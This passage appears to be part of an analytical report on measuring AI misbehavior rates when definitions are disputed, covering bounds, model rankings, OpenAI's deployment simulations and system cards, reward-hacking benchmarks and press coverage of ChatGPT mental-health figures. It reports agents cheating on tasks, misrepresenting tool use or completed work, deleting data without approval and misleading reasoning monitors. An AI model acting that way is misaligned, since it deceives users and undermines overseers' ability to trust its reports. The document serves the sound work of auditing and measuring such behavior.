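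The same reasoning works for a misbehavior rate. Suppose the auditor had applied only definition A, and knew from a small sample that about 2.5% of conversations were disputed but not which ones. The disputed conversations might include all 100 that A flagged, which would leave none that count as misbehavior under every reading. They might instead include none of the 100, and then 350 would count under at least one reading. The bounds would therefore be 0% to 3.5%, compared with 0.4% to 2.9% when the auditor knows which conversations are disputed.

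Judge models may help find disputed cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labeling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders, using the same instructions. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the coders. The researchers propose using disagreement among models to mark ambiguous texts, then computing bounds that don't require a true label for each one. But the models might all share a definition that many people reject. They would then agree on cases that people dispute, and the bounds would be too narrow. Several people could review a random sample of the conversations on which the models agree to estimate how often this happens.

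Nakamura and colleagues also found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among people and between people and models. An auditor should therefore try to improve the rubric before publishing a wide range.

### The case against false certainty

Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, argues that researchers often report exact figures that their data and assumptions can't support. In 2017, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health-care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain because it depended on how states, insurers, employers and others would respond, but it published no range. Manski warns that policymakers who take such figures at face value won't see the need for better research or for policies that hedge against error.

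He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers reach contradictory conclusions from different assumptions and each report their own as fact. In the 1990s, one study of US cocaine policy found drug treatment much more effective than any attempt to cut supply, while another found that intercepting drugs near their source worked at least as well as treatment. A committee of the National Research Council concluded that neither study was a persuasive basis for policy.

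If two auditors published 1.0% and 2.3% as "the sycophancy rate" of the same chatbot, they would seem to contradict each other in the same way, but both auditors could be right, unlike the cocaine studies.

### Supervaluationism

The recount of "sycophantic" replies resembles supervaluationism, a view in the philosophy of language about vague words. On this view, a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If A and B are the only acceptable definitions, then "this reply is sycophantic" is true in 40 conversations, false in 9,710, and neither in 250.

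The view supports a stronger conclusion than that the rate lies between 0.4% and 2.9%. Each definition has to apply to all the conversations at once, and both then give a rate of at least 1.0%. The claim "at least 1.0% of these conversations are sycophantic" is therefore true, even though only 0.4% are sycophantic under both definitions. At least 60 of the 250 disputed conversations must count, although no particular one of them definitely does. The definitional range therefore describes the overall rate, while the case-by-case bounds of 0.4% and 2.9% describe what we can say about individual conversations.

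Other philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, there is a single true rate, and Imbens and Manski's shorter interval is the appropriate one. Neither view helps an auditor choose the definitions. People who disagree about whether B is an acceptable meaning of "sycophantic" will also disagree about whether "at most 1.0%" is true.

### Averaging the definitions

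Some readers will want one number, and an auditor could give them a weighted average. With equal weights, the rates under definitions A and B average 1.65%, which matches neither rate. The meaning of this average depends on what the weights represent.

If a regulator is about to choose between A and B and is equally likely to choose either, the weights are probabilities and 1.65% is the expected rate under the eventual ruling. A developer who will have to review every sycophantic conversation could reasonably plan for 165 per 10,000 conversations. If the weights are the shares of reviewers who hold each definition, the average is the soft-label prevalence, and the weights depend on whoever chose the panel. Guerdan and colleagues describe an earlier system that averages people's predicted ratings, and point out that its weights are a normative choice by the designer. If the weights represent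 how much harm each behavior does, the average is a harm score rather than a rate.

An average can mislead when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the regulator will fine any developer whose rate exceeds 2%, and a developer's rate is equally likely to turn out to be 1.0% or 2.3%. The average, 1.65%, is below the threshold, but the developer has an even chance of being fined.

The usual argument for averaging, that errors cancel out, doesn't apply to A and B because they aren't estimates of the same quantity. Climate scientists often average the predictions of many models of the same future temperature, and the average tends to be more accurate than the individual models. Manski notes that this may be simple algebra, since the squared error of an average prediction can never exceed the average squared error of the separate predictions.

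Manski makes a similar complaint about medicine. One analysis combined 134 studies of weight-loss surgery and reported that patients lost an average of 61.2% of their excess weight. The studies covered different patients and measured weight loss in different ways, and he argues that it isn't clear what a doctor treating a specific group of patients should conclude from the average.

### Can anyone act on a range?

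When an auditor publishes a range, critics may quote the top and the developer may quote the bottom. This does little harm if each end is labeled with its definition. For example, "1.0%, counting only undeserved praise" is accurate, and it is the right figure for a reader who cares only about undeserved praise. The case-by-case bound of 0.4% would be wrong as a sycophancy rate under either definition, which is a reason to keep the case-by-case bounds out of the headline.

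Another worry is that an auditor can manipulate the width of the range. Adding a definition that counts every compliment might raise the upper end to 30%, and readers could conclude that nobody knows the rate. Dropping B would make the result look precise. But a single rate is at least as easy to manipulate, and readers can't see what the auditor left out. Auditors can help by naming the definition behind each end and giving the range without it. If removing one definition shrinks the range from 1.0%–30% to 1.0%–2.3%, readers can judge whether that definition belongs.

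The oldest objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. In 1954, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's report on male sexual behavior and suggested allowing for the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later played the idea down because it produced errors too large to be useful. Manski recalls an econometrician telling him at a conference in 1988 that clients need a single number. Manski suggests that the Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate and, if it must also give one figure, choose it from within that range by a fixed convention. An auditor could similarly name a main definition in advance and print the rates under the other definitions beside the main rate.

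Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose a developer has promised to retrain its chatbot if more than 0.2% of conversations are sycophantic. Even the lowest figure here, 0.3%, is above that, so the developer has to retrain whichever definition is right. The dispute would matter again when the developer decides what to train the chatbot to stop doing.

If a customer's contract instead requires a rate below 2%, the chatbot passes under A but fails under B. More data won't settle this, so the parties have to agree on a definition or choose a rule for acting without one.

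Decision theory offers several such rules. Suppose the developer could switch to a slower model that does neither thing, and considers the delay as costly as 180 sycophantic replies per 10,000 conversations. The costs, measured in sycophantic replies, are:

| | Judged by A | Judged by B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 100 | 230 |
| Switch to the slower model | 180 | 180 |

Neither option is better under both definitions. A developer who wants to limit the worst outcome should switch, because 180 is less than 230. Manski favors a rule called minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available under the same definition. Keeping the current model could turn out 50 worse than switching (230 − 180), and switching could turn out 80 worse than keeping it (180 − 100), so a developer following this rule should keep it. If the developer can split users between the two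 models, moving 38% of them to the slower one limits the gap from the better option to about 31 under either definition.

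## Comparing models and tracking change when the label is disputed

A company choosing between two chatbots may not need to settle on a definition of sycophancy. Reviewers who disagree about whether one chatbot's rate is 1% or 3% may still agree that its competitor is worse, because each of them judges more of the competitor's replies to be sycophantic. The same applies to a developer checking whether a new model improves on the old one.

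### When a ranking survives

The statement "model 1 is less sycophantic than model 2" survives a disputed label under three conditions:

- Both models answered the same prompts, or prompts sampled in the same way from the same kind of use.
- The same reviewers or judge model graded both with the same rubric.
- Model 1 has the lower rate under every definition on the auditor's list.

Published figures often fail the first two. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three figures for how often AI agents cheat on cybersecurity tasks: 0.3% of all logs in an audit by the US standards agency NIST, 3.4% of successful attempts in a study called Meerkat, and 37.1% of successful attempts in new tests of 22 models. The paper concludes that the problem is an order of magnitude worse than the earlier audits suggested, but the NIST figure has a different denominator from the other two. In the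 new tests, agents passed 41.5% of the time and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts. That is still far above 0.3%, but the detection methods also differed. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current review tool, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

A comparison within the new tests is more reliable, because the tasks and the audit stayed the same while the instructions to the agents changed. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. It also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test's infrastructure, so counting only web searches would overstate the improvement.

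### A ranking that reverses

Suppose an auditor grades 10,000 conversations with each of two chatbots, using two definitions of sycophancy. The narrow definition covers only blatant flattery, and the broad one adds replies that agree too readily.

| | Narrow | Broad | Milder cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Model 2 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Model 1 flatters less but gives in more, so it is better under the narrow definition and worse under the broad one. Both gaps are larger than sampling error would explain, though only slightly under the narrow definition, so more data would probably confirm both rankings.

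The auditor can work out how much the milder cases have to matter before the ranking changes. If each one counts as a fraction w of a blatant case, the models tie when

0.4 + 2.6w = 0.6 + 1.4w

which gives w = 1/6. A reader who thinks a milder case is more than a sixth as bad as a blatant one should prefer model 2. Soft labels have the same tipping point. If more than a sixth of the reviewers hold the broad definition, model 1 gets the higher soft-label prevalence, so whoever picks the panel may also be picking the winner.

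The ranking of the two models compared earlier on SWE-DeceptionBench also reverses depending on what counts. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 by one response in 240 when only unrequested deception counted, but far worse when complicity counted too.

A ranking of two models can hold under every definition even when their definitional ranges overlap. Suppose model 3 has a rate of 0.2% under the narrow definition and 1.5% under the broad one, while model 2 has rates of 0.6% and 2.0%. The ranges overlap, but model 3 has the lower rate under both definitions. The overlap would matter only to someone who applied the broad definition to one model and the narrow definition to the other.

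If model 3 has the lower rate under every listed definition, it also has the lower rate under any fixed weighting of them. An unlisted definition could still reverse the order. For example, a medium definition, stricter than the broad one and looser than the narrow one, could give 1.4% for model 3 and 0.7% for model 2 without contradicting any of the other figures. An auditor with severity levels should therefore compare the models at every level, not just the highest and lowest.

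### Ratios and differences

"Model 3 is better" is a weaker claim than "model 3 is sycophantic a third as often", and the weaker claim survives more easily. Model 3's rate is a third of model 2's under the narrow definition but three quarters of it under the broad one. In general,

broad ratio = narrow ratio × (growth of model 3's rate / growth of model 2's rate)

where growth means the broad rate divided by the narrow rate. Model 3's rate grows 7.5-fold and model 2's about 3.3-fold, so the ratio more than doubles. It would carry over unchanged only if the broader definition multiplied both rates by the same number.

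Whether a rate has halved can also depend on the definition. If a developer cuts blatant flattery from 1.0% to 0.5% and leaves the milder cases at 2.0%, the narrow rate halves but the broad rate falls only from 3.0% to 2.5%, or by a sixth. Both rates fall by 0.5 percentage points because the rate of milder cases didn't change. If the milder cases had halved too, both rates would have halved, but the narrow rate would have fallen by 0.5 points and the broad rate by 1.5. An auditor who wants to say "halved" without naming a definition should check that the rate halved under each one.

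### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI compares a new model with an old one on the same conversations before releasing the new one. OpenAI samples real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model then labels the replies using a fixed rubric for each kind of misbehavior. The share it flags, usually stated per 100,000 replies, is the forecast. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same judge on real traffic.

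OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior, spanning disallowed content and misaligned actions such as deceiving the user about tool use. The median error was 1.5-fold, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

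The simulation predicted the direction of a change more accurately when the change was large. When a real rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right 84% of the time. Among the 27 changes in disallowed content that Williams and colleagues list separately, it got 12 of the 13 large changes right but only 8 of the 14 smaller ones, which is little better than chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the GPT-5.6 models in July, used the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. Both models continued past GPT-5.5 conversations, so the comparison meets the first two conditions for a valid ranking. Disallowed content was about equally common overall in both models. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Two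 misaligned behaviors also became less common: concealing uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresenting completed work by about 30%.

These four changes passed a lenient test for statistical significance. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons between identical models could produce about two "significant" changes by chance. Only the mental health change reaches 1.5-fold, the size at which the earlier forecasts reliably predicted direction. OpenAI has since altered the simulation, which may now predict small changes better.

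### Simulation error and label error

To test the simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo its own past conversations and compared how often the simulated and real replies were flagged. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior, where several errors were too large to be noise.

A 1.2-fold error means that the forecast differs by a factor of 1.2 from the rate the judge finds in real traffic, which may not be the true rate of misbehavior. The same judge labels the simulated replies and the real ones, so any mistake it makes on both cancels out. A judge could even get a perfect score on this check with labels that had nothing to do with misbehavior. Suppose the judge flags 20 replies per 100,000 for concealing uncertainty in both the simulation and real traffic, while a critic with a stricter definition would count only 10. The simulation error is zero,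 but the critic still thinks the published rate is twice what it should be.

OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviors, but says they can still give a useful signal about the direction of change. That is reasonable if the judge's false alarms are equally common for both models. Suppose the true rate falls from 10 per 100,000 for the old model to 5 for the new one, and the judge catches every case but adds 20 false alarms per 100,000 for each model. The flag rate then falls from 30 to 25, which is the right direction but a drop of a sixth instead of a half. If the judge instead adds 26 false alarms per 100,000 for the new model, the flag rate rises from 30 to 31 even though the true rate fell.

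OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts compared with GPT-5.4, but adds that removing identifying details may have caused false positives that affected the two models differently. In a separate test on difficult prompts, the share of replies graded safe in the hate category fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. Staff traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. Auditors who investigate surprising results should also check unexpectedly good ones, or the corrections will all favor the new model.

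A model's style of reasoning can also make its misbehavior easier or harder to detect. OpenAI tested monitors that read only a model's written reasoning. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the false impression often became clear only in the final answer, so the monitor missed more cases. On tasks where an agent might destroy a user's work, GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more openly, which made them easier to catch. The judges in the deployment simulation label the whole final turn, so this problem should affect them less. But if a judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 63% between two models, the measured rate would drop by 30% even if behavior had not changed.

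For coding agents, OpenAI grades misaligned actions from 0 to 4 by severity. It found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but almost entirely at low severity, and both models had a level 3 rate of 0.01%. GPT-5.5 was therefore worse only if low-severity actions counted. GPT-5.6 Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The line between levels is also uncertain. When OpenAI's staff chose 63 transcripts they considered borderline level 3, the monitor rated them level 3 or above 69% of the time and level 2 or above 98% of the time.

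### When the rubric changes between reports

In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or 56 per 100,000, would break its harassment policy. In July, it reported 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is 85% lower, but OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the new simulation. Most of the apparent drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement or in the sampled conversations.

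OpenAI says the simulation changed so much that the real rates for GPT-5.5 aren't comparable with the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card, so it could not fairly check those forecasts. It also says the new severity levels are similar to the old ones but not directly comparable.

A new taxonomy causes the same problem. In July, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category in its tests on difficult prompts because the two overlapped. Williams and colleagues report real rates for GPT-5.4 of 39.0 per 100,000 for hate and 63.4 for harassment, so the model's rate for the merged category could be anywhere from 63.4 (if all the hate cases were also harassment) to 102.4 (if none were).

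To bridge a break like this, an auditor can relabel an old sample with the new rules. Williams and colleagues did so for GPT-5, recomputing its scores on difficult prompts because the graders had changed since the original report. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 conversations from each of two years and applies both rubrics to both samples:

| | 2025 conversations | 2026 conversations |
|---|---|---|
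| Old rubric | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| New rubric | 1.5% | 1.2% |

An auditor who switched rubrics between reports would publish 2.0% and then 1.2%, a fall of 40%. Measured with the same rubric both times, the rate fell by 20% under the new rubric and by 5% under the old one. Both of these single-rubric comparisons are fair, and they differ only because the rubrics define misbehavior differently.

Relabeling only the 200 old conversations that the old rubric flagged would miss any that only the new rubric counts. Suppose the new rubric keeps 120 of the 200 and adds 30 that the old one passed over. Relabeling only the flagged ones would give 1.2% for 2025 instead of 1.5%, and the improvement would disappear. The 30 are spread among 9,800 unflagged conversations, so a hand check of 1,000 would find about three. A judge model that can relabel the whole sample is much better suited to finding them, provided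 the auditor still has the old conversations.

The auditor also cannot rely on one fixed factor to convert old rates to new ones. The new rubric gives 75% of the old rate in 2025 but 63% in 2026, because the kinds of sycophancy changed along with the amount. Replacing the judge model can also make earlier and later rates incomparable, even when the rubric stays the same, so the auditor should run both judges on at least one sample before retiring the old one.

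### How large a gap is large enough

Outside auditors can put models from different companies through the same tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

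*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a definition under which an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. Reviewers could usually agree about tampering, but the other two criteria leave more room for dispute. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and filed no report, which may be cheating or carelessness. In its own evaluations, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, instead counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that rule, whether deleting the file was cheating would depend on what the instructions allowed.

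A scenario's cheating rate can depend entirely on how reviewers read one ambiguous instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably take "your ability" to include them. The cheating rate is 0% on that reading and 100% on the stricter one. When the instructions defined "your ability" as relying on the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs.

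Each scenario counts for 4 percentage points in Gray Swan's average. If reviewers decided that the behavior in one scenario wasn't cheating, the gap between two models could shrink by at most 4 points, which is enough to erase the 3.9-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%). Reviewers would have to reclassify the behavior in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to erase the 62-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

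A rival definition might instead change the labels of scattered runs across all the scenarios. If it relabels at most a share r of each model's runs, it can raise the lower rate by at most r and reduce the higher one by at most r, so it can't reverse a gap of more than 2r. In the comparison of four judges of deception, the two that differed most disagreed on 30.5% of responses, in a sample chosen so that half were flagged. If that share of each model's runs were relabeled, always in Gemini 3.8 Flash's favor, the 62-point gap would shrink to 1 point. A real change of definition would be very unlikely to have that effect, because it would tend to move both models' rates in the same direction.

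So the best model would still rank above the worst under almost any definition of cheating, but a change in definition could reorder models with similar rates. A large ratio between two low rates does little to prevent this. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but the gap is only 3.3 points, less than one scenario. Sampling error also matters at that scale. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the same as Fable 5.2.

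Test designers can avoid some disputes by making the label automatic. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can record whether the agent used one. This suits comparisons between models, but the definition is narrow, so an agent that ignores the planted loopholes and finds its own would look honest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, judge models and a check for edited test files to measure cheating on programming problems, and compared all three methods with human review. The judge models were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. If two models rank the same way on an automatic measure and on a judge's broader one, the ranking is much less likely to depend on what the judge counted as cheating.

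## How published rates are read, and misread

Most people learn about such rates from news stories, which rarely have room for the rubric. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, along with several warnings about them. News outlets covered the estimates within days, and their stories show which warnings reached readers.

### OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure

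OpenAI was announcing an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. The company had also written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress in a conversation and to good and bad responses. It then published figures on how many people show these signs and, separately, how much less often the updated model responds badly.

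The figures about people are shares of weekly users. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, around 0.15% showed explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It called this an initial analysis and said the estimates might "change materially" as its taxonomies, its methods and its users' behavior changed. It also warned that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low rates, and that later figures might not be comparable.

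One reason, given in a footnote, is that OpenAI has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. When a condition is this rare, the false positives can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI did not publish its false-positive rate or say whether it had corrected its estimates for false positives.

OpenAI compared the new model's responses with those of older models in three ways:

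| Fall in undesired responses | Real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

OpenAI published the reductions in the first two columns. Those in the last column are calculated from the scores it published for the automated tests. On conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, for example, the share of responses that complied with the taxonomy rose from 27% to 92%, so the share that failed fell from 73% to 8%. The columns differ in the older model, the conversations and the graders, so nobody can tell from them whether clinicians were stricter than the automated grader.

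OpenAI gave no starting rate for real traffic. A 65% reduction could mean that bad responses fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Readers therefore can't work out from the disclosure how often ChatGPT still responds badly to someone in crisis.

The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% was about whether responses were desirable, so it applies to the middle column. If two clinicians disagree on 29% of responses and reject equally many, each alone rejects about one in seven of all responses. This is a good reason to treat the 39% to 52% reductions as approximate, but it isn't evidence for or against the 0.07% and 0.15% figures, for which OpenAI published no agreement rate.

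### From percentages to head counts

OpenAI published only percentages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so reporters multiplied the percentages by that figure to get numbers of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* arrived at 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond to the chatbot, and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves. The multiplication is correct, and it is useful because 0.15% sounds negligible even when it represents 1.2 million people. But any error in the percentage carries over to the number of people. If half of the flagged users were false positives, the 1.2 million would be 600,000.

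Press coverage kept some of the caveats. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same head counts but adds that they are rough estimates and that the categories overlap. Platformer omits both points but correctly says that the clinicians' disagreement, "as much as 29 percent", was about responses.

The overlap matters when anyone adds the groups together. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* adds all three and gets nearly three million people. OpenAI had noted that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so the number of different people could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 2.96 million, if they don't overlap.

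Gizmodo also converts the message rates, using OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion messages a week. For psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages comes to 1.8 million. False alarms could make up most of the count of people. Suppose that OpenAI counts a user whenever one message is flagged, and that 30% of the flagged messages are false alarms, each from a different person. Those 540,000 false alarms would account for nearly all of the 560,000 people, and a small group of real cases would have written the other flagged messages. This is an extreme case, but the published figures don't rule it out, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it gets from messages to users.

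Other stories contain plain mistakes. In *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering Mental Health Crises*, Landymore writes that 2.4 million people confide suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. But 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million, and 2.4 million is the sum of the suicide and attachment groups. Politis' *Over One Million ChatGPT Users Express Suicidal Thoughts* gives the rate for psychosis and mania as 0.7% instead of 0.07%. Readers could catch this error because the story also gives a count of nearly 600,000 people, while 0.7% of 800 million is 5.6 million.

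The head count also grew without anyone measuring it again. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, raised the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but contained no new prevalence estimates. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the ten-month-old 0.15% by 900 million and got "over 1.35 million people" a week. NPR made the figure conditional on the user count being accurate, but not on the percentage, which is less certain. A reader who remembered 1.2 million from the previous fall would see an increase of 150,000 suicidal people. That increase comes entirely from applying the old rate to a larger user count, which assumes the rate stayed the same after OpenAI changed the model and about 100 million people joined.

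### Four misreadings

News reports can treat a flagged conversation as evidence of more than the flag shows. OpenAI estimated how many users have conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Sky News' *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* describes these in its first sentence as conversations indicating that people "are planning to take their own lives", while its headline refers to people talking about suicide. Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, describes 1.2 million people as discussing taking their own lives.

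These descriptions cover different groups. People who talk to ChatGPT about suicide include bereaved parents, novelists and nursing students, so there are probably more of them than OpenAI's definition covers. There are probably fewer people planning to die than it covers. The 1.2 million figure can't be right for all of these groups, and readers can't tell that it refers to a fourth, the one defined in OpenAI's taxonomy.

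Some coverage also merged the categories. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, which covered only psychosis and mania. The headline of The BMJ's *ChatGPT* (2025) puts the number of users showing signs of "mental health distress and mania" at more than a million, although the estimate for psychosis and mania gives about half that.

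A flag is even weaker evidence of causes. OpenAI counted signs of psychosis in what people wrote, whatever the cause, but Landymore's article presents the figure as a measure of episodes "being caused by ChatGPT". Platformer notes that the wider mental health crisis began before ChatGPT, and cites a figure of 12.6% for Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year, one country and people who may never have mentioned such thoughts to a chatbot, so comparing it with 0.15% a week can't show whether ChatGPT makes things better or worse. It does show that many users would display these signs even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

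**Some news reports took a rate on hard cases as the rate in ordinary use.** In OpenAI's automated tests, the new GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to draw bad responses, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". Sky News mentioned that the conversations were challenging but still concluded that tens of thousands of people might be exposed to harmful content. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) went further, reporting that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines "but admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time".

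OpenAI did not admit this. The 9% is a share of difficult test conversations, and the tests graded responses on several safety conditions, so a response could give the helpline number and still fail. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since OpenAI picked difficult conversations, but the company hasn't published it. This 9% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 9% for sycophancy, which came from ordinary conversations. The Decoder reports the test scores without mentioning that the cases were hard, so its readers could make a milder version of the same mistake.

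**Readers can mistake decimal places for precision.** These rates have two decimal places because they are small, and 0.07% has only one significant digit. Rounding alone allows anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people. The message rate of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range. Multiplying a rounded rate then gives a result that looks more exact than the inputs, as in NPR's "over 1.35 million", where "over" presents a rough estimate as a minimum.

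**A confidence interval can be mistaken for the total uncertainty.** OpenAI gave no intervals for its user rates, and adding them might not have helped much. If it had sampled a million users and flagged 1,500, the 95% interval would run from about 0.142% to 0.158%. That is 1.2 million people, give or take about 60,000, and most readers would conclude that the true number of suicidal users lies in that range. But the interval wouldn't account for false positives, missed cases or uncertainty about what counts as an explicit indicator. A broader definition might double the rate in the same sample. An interval this narrow could therefore mislead readers more than "around 0.15%" alone.

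### Experiments on communicating uncertainty

Publishers often leave uncertainty out because they expect that including it would reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic on a subject such as unemployment or migration, presented either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

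Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* states the result for numerical uncertainty more strongly, saying that people become less confident in the number, as they should, without losing trust in whoever published it. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* quotes van der Bles as warning that very uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes", which may leave people feeling misled.

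In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people might have had less patience with uncertain figures. In an international survey experiment with 10,519 participants, giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in the source. Saying that there was uncertainty without saying how much could lower both, though the effect varied between countries.

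OpenAI's warnings were of this vaguer kind. The company told readers that its estimates might change materially, but not whether that meant by a tenth or by a factor of ten. These experiments suggest that giving a range would have reduced trust in the company only slightly. Reporters might also have found a range easier to repeat than a warning, since "between 0.1% and 0.3%" can replace "0.15%" in a sentence, but none of the experiments tested what reporters do.

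#### When the sources disagree

A range around an unemployment figure describes uncertainty about one quantity. Reviewers of AI misbehavior disagree about what to count, and the research closest to that kind of dispute is less reassuring.

In *Conflict Aversion*, Michael Smithson (1999) compared two situations that contain equivalent information. In one, two equally believable sources give the same ambiguous answer. In the other, each source gives a definite answer, but the two answers conflict. Across three studies, people generally preferred the ambiguous sources that agreed. This preference was clear when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. In both cases, they judged the conflicting sources less credible.

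*A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) found a similar contrast across 48 experiments. It sorted uncertainty into four kinds: gaps in knowledge, measurement error expressed as ranges or probabilities, the tentativeness of science in general, and disagreement among experts. Ranges and probabilities tended to have harmless or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects.

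This suggests that it matters how a dispute over definitions is presented to the public. Two auditors who separately announce sycophancy rates of 1.0% and 2.3% for the same chatbot will seem to contradict each other. If both sign a statement that the rate is 1.0% counting undeserved praise and 2.3% counting unchallenged accounts, readers will see that they agree on both figures. Smithson's results suggest that the joint statement would be more credible, although people showed little preference between conflict and ambiguity for bad outcomes, and sycophancy is a bad outcome.

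Applying these findings to auditors is a stretch, though. Smithson's sources disagreed about a fact, and the experts in Gustafson and Rice's review mostly disagreed about scientific claims, so at most one side could be right, whereas both auditors can be right. Readers might find the auditors' disagreement easier to accept once someone explains this, or they might take the explanation as an excuse and decide that the experts can't even agree on what they are measuring.

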